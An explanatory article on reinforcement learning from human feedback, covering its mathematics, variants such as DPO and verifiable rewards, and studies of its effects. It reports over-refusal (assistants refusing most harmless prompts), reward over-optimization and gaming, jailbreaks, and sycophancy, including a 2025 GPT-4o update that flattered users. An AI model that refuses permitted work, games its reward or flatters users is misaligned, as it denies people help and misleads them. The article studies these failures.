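# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment baseline, and how its safety results vary between training pipelines

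## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why is it called a baseline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Since 2022 RLHF has been the standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests.

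Researchers who propose a new way of aligning language models, which roughly means making them behave as people want, usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the baseline for comparison. This comparison is complicated because RLHF is a general procedure that leaves open the starting model, the example data, the raters, the algorithm and several numerical settings. Two models trained with RLHF can differ widely in how often they help with harmful requests. The mathematics of the method explains part of this difference.

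### From a base model to an assistant

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model can continue text but has not been trained to be an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, fragments of web-page metadata and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training is all the training that turned the first model into the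 second. A training pipeline is the full sequence of post-training stages, with their data, algorithms and settings.

The classic pipeline has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that later developers copied. The OpenAI team applied it to the base model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They argued that base models learn to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

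The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts that came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves, which produced about 13,000 training prompts. Like pretraining, SFT raises the probability of each next token in the example. Developers normally exclude the prompt's tokens from this calculation so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

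SFT alone produces a usable assistant, but each example shows the model only one response to copy. It doesn't show which responses to avoid or which of two decent responses is better. Good examples are also slow to write.

### The reward model

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built the modern method on that observation, using Atari games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore trained a neural network to supply the reward. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained the network to predict the answers.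 People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). The chance that a person prefers response A to response B is then

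P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the difference between two players' points giving the odds of a win. Only the gap counts. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction as it was.

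Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula fits the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). It is about 0.31 when the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower. Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each of about 33,000 prompts, their labelers ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a blend of somewhat different tastes, and its score is a stand-in for what people want.

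### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the SFT model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm updates the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels and updated the weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small.

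High reward is only half of the target. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the model's own responses, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so lowering β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

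Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that if a model is trained on the reward alone, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not fix it. In practice, researchers have seen this collapse as repetition, lost fluency and a lack of variety. The KL penalty counters the collapse and also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still accurate.

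The objective has an exact solution. The model that maximizes it has the probabilities

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. One consequence is that a response which the reference model would never write stays at zero, however high its reward. Real training only approximates the solution, and Korbak and colleagues accordingly separate two failures, aiming at the wrong distribution and not reaching the one aimed at.

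### One reward, many refusal rates

Suppose every response to a harmful request is either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the reward is 2 higher for a refusal. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters then prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Suppose also that the reference model refuses 10% of the time.

With β = 0.5, the weight on refusal is 0.1 × exp(2/0.5), or 5.46, and the weight on compliance stays at 0.9. After rescaling, the trained model refuses about 86% of the time. With β = 1, the weight on refusal is 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, and the model refuses about 45% of the time. If the reference model had refused half the time, the trained model would refuse about 88% of the time with β = 1. The table shows a few more cases with the same reward gap of 2.

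| Penalty | Reference refuses 1% | Reference refuses 10% | Reference refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| β = 2 | 3% | 23% | 73% |

Every refusal scores higher than every compliant answer, but training stops at 86% refusal because beyond that point the divergence penalty grows faster than the reward. With a reward of 0 for compliance and 2 for refusal, and β = 0.5, a model that always refuses has an average reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.15, for a net of 0.85. A model that refuses 86% of the time has an average reward of 1.72 and a penalty of 0.79, for a net of 0.93.

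The refusal rate ranges from 3% to 98% across the table, even though the raters' preferences and the reward model are identical in every cell. A published value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because the solution depends only on the ratio of reward to β. The examples in the SFT stage also matter for safety, even when the later stages are the same, because they set the refusal rate from which reinforcement learning starts. Real refusals do not all score alike, and real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the numbers show the direction of the effects but do not predict the refusal rate of any actual model.

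### DPO, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

The same solution yields a shortcut past the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the model which that reward would produce:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l this leaves

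P(w over l) = σ(β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

In the refusal example, with β = 0.5, refusals rose from 10% to 86% and compliance fell from 90% to 14%. Putting these numbers into the formula recovers the reward gap of 2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself to fit this formula to the recorded choices, using the loss that would otherwise train a reward model. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

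DPO and reinforcement learning share an ideal solution, but training on a limited set of comparisons can lead to different models. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO throughout their experiments. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, they give an example with three possible responses. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and never writes the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum once the second response has probability zero, even if 90% of the probability has moved to the third, which no rater evaluated. PPO's KL penalty prevents this because the reference model never writes the third response.

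Xu and colleagues count DPO as a kind of RLHF, and many writers use the term for all training on human preferences. In the strict sense, RLHF needs both a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Other variants change the source of the comparisons. With AI feedback, a language model makes them by following a rubric that people have written, and the formulas stay the same. People write about a page of text instead of making tens of thousands of comparisons, so the wording of that text is important. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for Claude.

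Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use preferences. A program checks the response, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, and the model receives a reward only if the check succeeds. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2025 position paper, likewise uses the term for training against automatically checkable signals rather than models of human preference. Few programs can decide whether a question about a toxic chemical deserves an answer, so developers tend to add RLVR to preference training. The Tülu 3 pipeline runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that made RLVR famous, finished with a round of reinforcement learning that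 combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

### Two senses of "baseline"

In one sense, the baseline is the method developers use by default. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using InstructGPT's methods with slight differences in data collection, and other companies followed. In 2024, Xu and colleagues called RLHF the most widely used way of aligning language models with human preferences. By November 2026, Lambert was describing it as "just one piece of post-training". Several recent pipelines train separate specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into a single model. Kimi K3, for example, combines nine specialists. The default in 2026 is a long pipeline that includes preference training, and pipelines vary more between laboratories than they did in 2022.

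In the other sense, a baseline is the comparison that a new method has to beat, and RLHF was at first the new method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to establish "an aligned baseline at current capability levels", and they tried the simplest techniques first. The main one was a 4,600-word prompt, placed before the user's question, that contained 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They considered human feedback complex and potentially costly, and thought it should be kept for goals that simpler methods could not reach. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, with GPT-3 under a good prompt, and with their own SFT model, and labelers preferred the RLHF version. By 2023 RLHF had itself become a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as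 a simpler alternative to RLHF with PPO and tested it against that method.

The two senses of "baseline" are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes new methods look better than they are. A published comparison tests a new method against one RLHF run, with one base model, one set of preferences and one β. Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depended heavily on details such as the batch size and how the reference model changes during training. A new method can therefore beat a poorly tuned RLHF run and still do worse than RLHF as a large laboratory practises it.

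### Alignment and refusal

Whether a method is "better than RLHF" also depends on what researchers measure. Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. More abstractly, they describe alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. Harmlessness includes refusing to help with dangerous acts, avoiding offensive or discriminatory content, and taking care with advice that could have serious consequences. Honesty includes accuracy, well-judged confidence, and openness about what the system can do. These criteria can conflict. For example, if someone asks for help building a bomb to use against others, the assistant must refuse that person to avoid contributing to the harm.

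InstructGPT shows that a model can be considered aligned and still comply with most harmful requests. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, and they left the harder question of harmful requests for later work. The resulting models followed the user's instructions in most cases, even when doing so could lead to real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues still considered the models successfully aligned to the labelers (mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia), the researchers who wrote the labeling instructions, and OpenAI's customers. Refusal became part of standard training later, when developers began to collect preference data in which the refusal is the preferred response.

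*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), concludes that RLHF and related methods have produced models that appear helpful, harmless and honest in many standard interactions. Such models still show failures in targeted tests for jailbreaks (disguised requests that get past a model's refusals), flattery of the user and gaming of the reward.

Most evidence on how safety differs between pipelines is about refusals, probably because they are easy to count. Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each response. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that give harmful help. A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, even though it also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A model can also have an unsafe rate of zero while inventing facts or agreeing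 with whatever its user believes.

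## What does RLHF improve, and by how much?

The largest measured gain from RLHF is in how much people like a model's answers. The effects on truthfulness, toxicity and bias are smaller, and some change direction between studies. Post-training also changes traits that raters weren't asked to judge, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), over those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had learned more than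 the tastes of the 40 contractors who produced it.

Prompting can achieve part of this gain without any training. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt with examples of good behavior, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so the prompt alone closed nearly half of the gap. SFT raised the ratings further, and reinforcement learning raised them again.

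InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse there than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

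InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. InstructGPT also produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, so the reduction seems to reflect better instruction following rather than a general tendency to avoid toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement on two tests of stereotyping.

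RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of it by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the scores. SFT and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

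### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added training in refusing harmful requests, which InstructGPT lacked. At Anthropic, they asked crowdworkers to converse with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations, the workers sought help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke the model into causing harm and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

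Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which were still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned against assuming that this would hold for real tasks.

Training for helpfulness conflicted with training for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think refusing is easier to learn than helping, so training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness lagged behind. Their data made this worse because workers had marked the more harmful response. The comparisons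 therefore taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller for larger reward models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%.

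The effect of RLHF on capabilities also depended on model size. RLHF made small models worse at question answering and similar tasks, but it improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, and left their performance about the same when it did. The one exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The effect also differed between pipelines as early as 2022. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion used in both founding studies, RLHF raised scores for Anthropic's large models, but scores fell for OpenAI's first version of InstructGPT.

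### A before-and-after test of five traits

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran a more controlled test on four small base models from 2023: three sizes of Pythia, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred responses, then trained one copy of the resulting checkpoint with PPO and another with DPO. They scored the models on five traits at every stage.

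| Trait | Test | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognize that 983 immoral actions are wrong | 31% fewer misses |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to draw toxic text | No clear change |
| Stereotypical bias | Say whether it agrees with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more agreement |
| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | 25% lower accuracy |
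| Privacy | Withhold details that the user asked it to keep private | 12% more leaks |

In machine ethics, the base models failed to recognize 56.8% of the immoral actions, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Bias rose by more than this improvement, with the models going from agreeing with fewer than 40% of the stereotypes to agreeing with more than 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data make a model more likely to agree with whatever its user claims.

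A simpler explanation for both results could be that training made the model answer yes more often. Yes was always the right answer on the ethics test, which used questions about whether an action was against human morality, and always the wrong answer on the bias test, which used questions about whether the model agreed with a stereotype. Answering yes more often would therefore improve the ethics score and worsen the bias score, even if the model's grasp of ethics and its view of any group stayed the same. Adding harmless actions and fair statements to the tests would distinguish a general shift toward yes from a real change in ethics or bias.

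The toxicity result is easier to explain from the data. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, and toxicity rose slightly at that stage. PPO and DPO learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, and they brought toxicity down again.

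The fall in truthfulness conflicts with the earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who used comparisons from the same collection and found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores for large models, with a gain that grew with size. Li and colleagues expect their trends to hold in larger models, but this earlier result is evidence against that for truthfulness. The conflict may be partly due to SFT on the preferred responses, which caused most of the loss in Li and colleagues' experiment and which Bai and colleagues did not use.

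Li and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples contributed to the changes. They used an influence function, which approximates how a model's loss on a test item would change if one training example counted for slightly more. This avoids retraining the model without each example. They applied it to the SFT model, the DPO model and, in place of PPO, a reward model. The estimates broadly matched the measured changes, and average scores were higher where more of the examples pushed in the observed direction. One example they flagged for bias answers a question about whether blonde people are dumb with "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not."

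They conclude that general preference data are poorly matched to specific traits such as privacy, and propose removing the most damaging examples. The estimates depend on several approximations, so retraining a model without the flagged examples would be a better test of the explanation.

### Base models and assistants in 2026

More recent studies compare a base model with the assistant its developer built from it. They measure the effect of the whole training pipeline, in which preference training may be only one of several stages, so any improvement or decline cannot be attributed to RLHF alone.

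*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) makes this comparison for five small open models. The table gives the base model's score first and the assistant's second. Lower scores are better in every column except mathematics.

| Model | Harmful help, many languages | Toxic text | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 19.8 → 0.8 | 48.2 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 4.6 | 56.0 → 84.0 |
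| Apertus | 12.2 → 0.7 | 45.9 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 82.6 | 49.9 → 63.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 7.9 → 7.8 | 3.6 → 83.2 | 67.6 → 80.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 → 2.1 | 45.9 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 52.5 | 75.4 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 45.7 → 3.8 | 27.9 → 79.8 | 85.1 → 94.5 |

Four of the five assistants give much less harmful help and write much less toxic text than their base models. The exception is Apertus v1.5, whose base model already scored as well as the finished assistant. The increase in over-refusal varies widely. Llama 3.1 became safer with hardly any increase, while both Apertus assistants refused more than 80% of the prompts in a test of supposedly harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about 20% of those prompts to be harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is above zero but far below 80%.

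Base models are also hard to score. On XSTest, an English test with 200 unsafe prompts, the Llama 3.1 base model has an unsafe rate of 0%, but the judge could score fewer than half of its replies. A model that rambles instead of answering can look safe, so a before-and-after comparison can understate how much post-training improved safety.

Other comparisons from 2026 found changes that a safety test would miss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of base models and assistants. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1%. The formatting that marks chat turns added a little more error.

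Assistants are also worse than base models at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the distance between models' choices and the stated odds, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

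Post-training shifts some traits in different directions in different models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh a person's own preferences against cultural norms. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, toward personal preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested beliefs about simple facts, such as the locations of cities. Assistants held these beliefs more stably than base models in 77.8% of comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely and some comparisons went the other way.

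### Why the gains are uneven

Training on preference comparisons should improve a trait when raters can see the difference between the two responses and their instructions tell them to look for it. Following requests meets both conditions, and InstructGPT improved most on this trait.

Instructions to raters can also have a stronger effect than intended. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and suspect this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

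People find accuracy harder to judge than tone. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The reward model learned a similar weakness, scoring a confident but subtly wrong account of American elections far above an honest admission of ignorance. A model can earn reward from such errors without improving, which is one of the general problems with RLHF.

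Some traits can only be judged across many responses. A rater who reads one answer about one religion cannot tell whether the model would be kinder about another, which may be why preference training does so little to reduce bias. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their models more positive about every racial and religious group they tested, but they could not say whether the gaps between groups had changed. Calibration is similar, because it takes many answers to check whether a model that states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

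What raters can see is only part of the explanation, because SFT also has side effects. Mistral 7B, which its developer describes as trained without RLHF, lost more of its ability to choose at random than Llama 3.1, which was trained with RLHF. The distance increased by 0.26 for Mistral 7B and by 0.15 for Llama 3.1.

### Does RLHF teach or elicit?

Many researchers think that RLHF mostly brings out behavior that the base model already had. The mathematics partly supports this view, since the exact solution to the RLHF objective only reweights responses that the reference model could already write. But reweighting can make a behavior common even if users of the reference model rarely saw it. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request once in 10,000 tries. If the reward for refusing is 9.2β higher than the reward for complying, the trained model refuses about half the time.

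In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or selects among existing behaviors, a question they called "perhaps ill-defined". They noticed that for much of training, reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This is expected for small changes, because if training moves a model by a small amount d, reward rises roughly in proportion to d and the divergence in proportion to d². They conjectured that training selects among existing behaviors while this relationship holds, and that a departure from it might be a sign of new skills. The relationship by itself shows only that the model has not moved far.

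In other results from 2022, a good prompt without RLHF achieved nearly half of InstructGPT's advantage in human preference. RLHF improved the programming ability of Anthropic's large code models, but prompting the same models without RLHF worked slightly better.

The best-known version of the view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mainly changes a model's style and leaves its core capabilities unchanged. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the hypothesis to LIMA, a 2023 paper. Later researchers found that the changes occur mostly in the first few tokens of a response and in words that mark its style.

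"Superficial" was never well defined, so *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a measure. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, where the program may use the model. In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs using a base model could often perform well, but sometimes only if they were megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. This supports the hypothesis, since the base model already had the capability, but "superficial" is misleading because shrinking the program from megabytes to under a kilobyte is a large practical change.

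Evidence from inside the models is consistent with this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the components that lead an assistant to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, then looked for them in the base model. Of the 20 most important, 16 were the same in both models. Post-training strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion but barely changed those that retrieve the correct answer.

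Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea from single behaviors to character. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. It is unclear how far this will hold as developers scale up reinforcement learning, a question raised in a LessWrong discussion of the model. One participant there points to a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

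On balance, the evidence for elicitation is good for RLHF as developers practised it in 2022, when it used a tiny fraction of the computing power of pretraining. The evidence is weaker for long runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks, where a model has far more opportunity to learn something new. Even where elicitation is the right description, the base model can produce both refusals and harmful answers, and the training pipeline determines which become common.

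### Human preferences in current pipelines

Developers still train on preferences, but people supply less of the judgement than they did in 2022, when Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anthropic now also trains its Claude models on a written constitution. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model criticized the constitution's rule on constraints it must always follow. Anthropic's plain-language account of the *persona selection model* describes an aim for post-training that would also have fit the 2022 assistant: to promote knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppress ineffective or harmful ones.

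In 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues built their own safety training for several open models, using SFT followed by DPO with only AI feedback. The model being trained wrote candidate responses and a second language model labelled them, which produced 58,272 preference pairs for one of the Apertus models. People only checked the quality of a sample of the prompts. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

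## Where does RLHF fall short as a general method of alignment?

A model trained with RLHF can raise its reward-model score in ways people would not want, and it can behave differently on prompts unlike those in training. It can also learn to aim for a high score as a goal in itself, or the training can change little beyond the first words of its answers. Researchers have experimental evidence for all of these failures, although much of it comes from small models or settings built to provoke them.

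### Over-optimizing the reward model

Every reward model scores some responses too highly, and reinforcement learning moves the language model toward those responses. The responses improve at first, but past some point, more training raises the reward model's score while the quality of the responses falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

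*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the classic measurement of this effect, used a model in place of human raters because tracking people's opinions through a whole training run would take a huge number of ratings. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized language models against them, and measured how the gold score changed.

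Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At c times that distance, it is c × (1 − log c) times its peak value, whatever the values of α and β.

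| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gold score, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

A run that stops at half the ideal distance from the starting model gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that goes to twice the ideal distance gets only 61%. At 2.7 times the ideal distance, the model is no better than before training. In real training, developers have no gold score, so they don't know what the ideal distance is.

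Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delayed the decline, and more comparisons generally helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

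For true quality to decline, the reward model has to get worse as responses move away from its training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to favor length, and the language model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the score equaled true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed, half of any gain in the score would be real on average, so true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

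Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. It is still unclear how far a model can safely move with a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this by treating the amount of preference data and the distance moved as two separate budgets.

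The standard reply is that developers can collect fresh comparisons on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model. If the constants stay the same from round to round, the formula implies that splitting a run of length d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Fresh data can correct a reward model that misjudges what raters prefer, but not the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their experiment, since their gold standard was right by definition.

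### Sycophancy

Human raters like to be told they are right, so a model trained on their choices can learn sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A reward model that predicted raters' choices more accurately would also reproduce this bias more accurately.

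A slight bias in the ratings can produce a strong bias in the model. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable response 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reference model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the policy that exactly maximizes the RLHF objective agrees with them 65% of the time.

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal,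 which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy.

This diagnosis is OpenAI's own and doesn't come from a controlled experiment, but it fits the mechanism well. Users' ratings are literally human feedback, and the user trials rewarded the same quality that the training did. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because the flattery was obvious to users. A model that was subtly wrong about medicine or law might have received the same ratings for much longer.

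### From chat to other settings

The RLHF objective covers only the prompts in the training set. A model's behavior on other prompts depends on how its training generalizes, which the formulas don't describe. Safety data for RLHF traditionally consist of conversations, as in the work of Bai and colleagues. But models now also work as agents that write code, run programs and use other software, and a harmful action in those settings may look nothing like a harmful answer.

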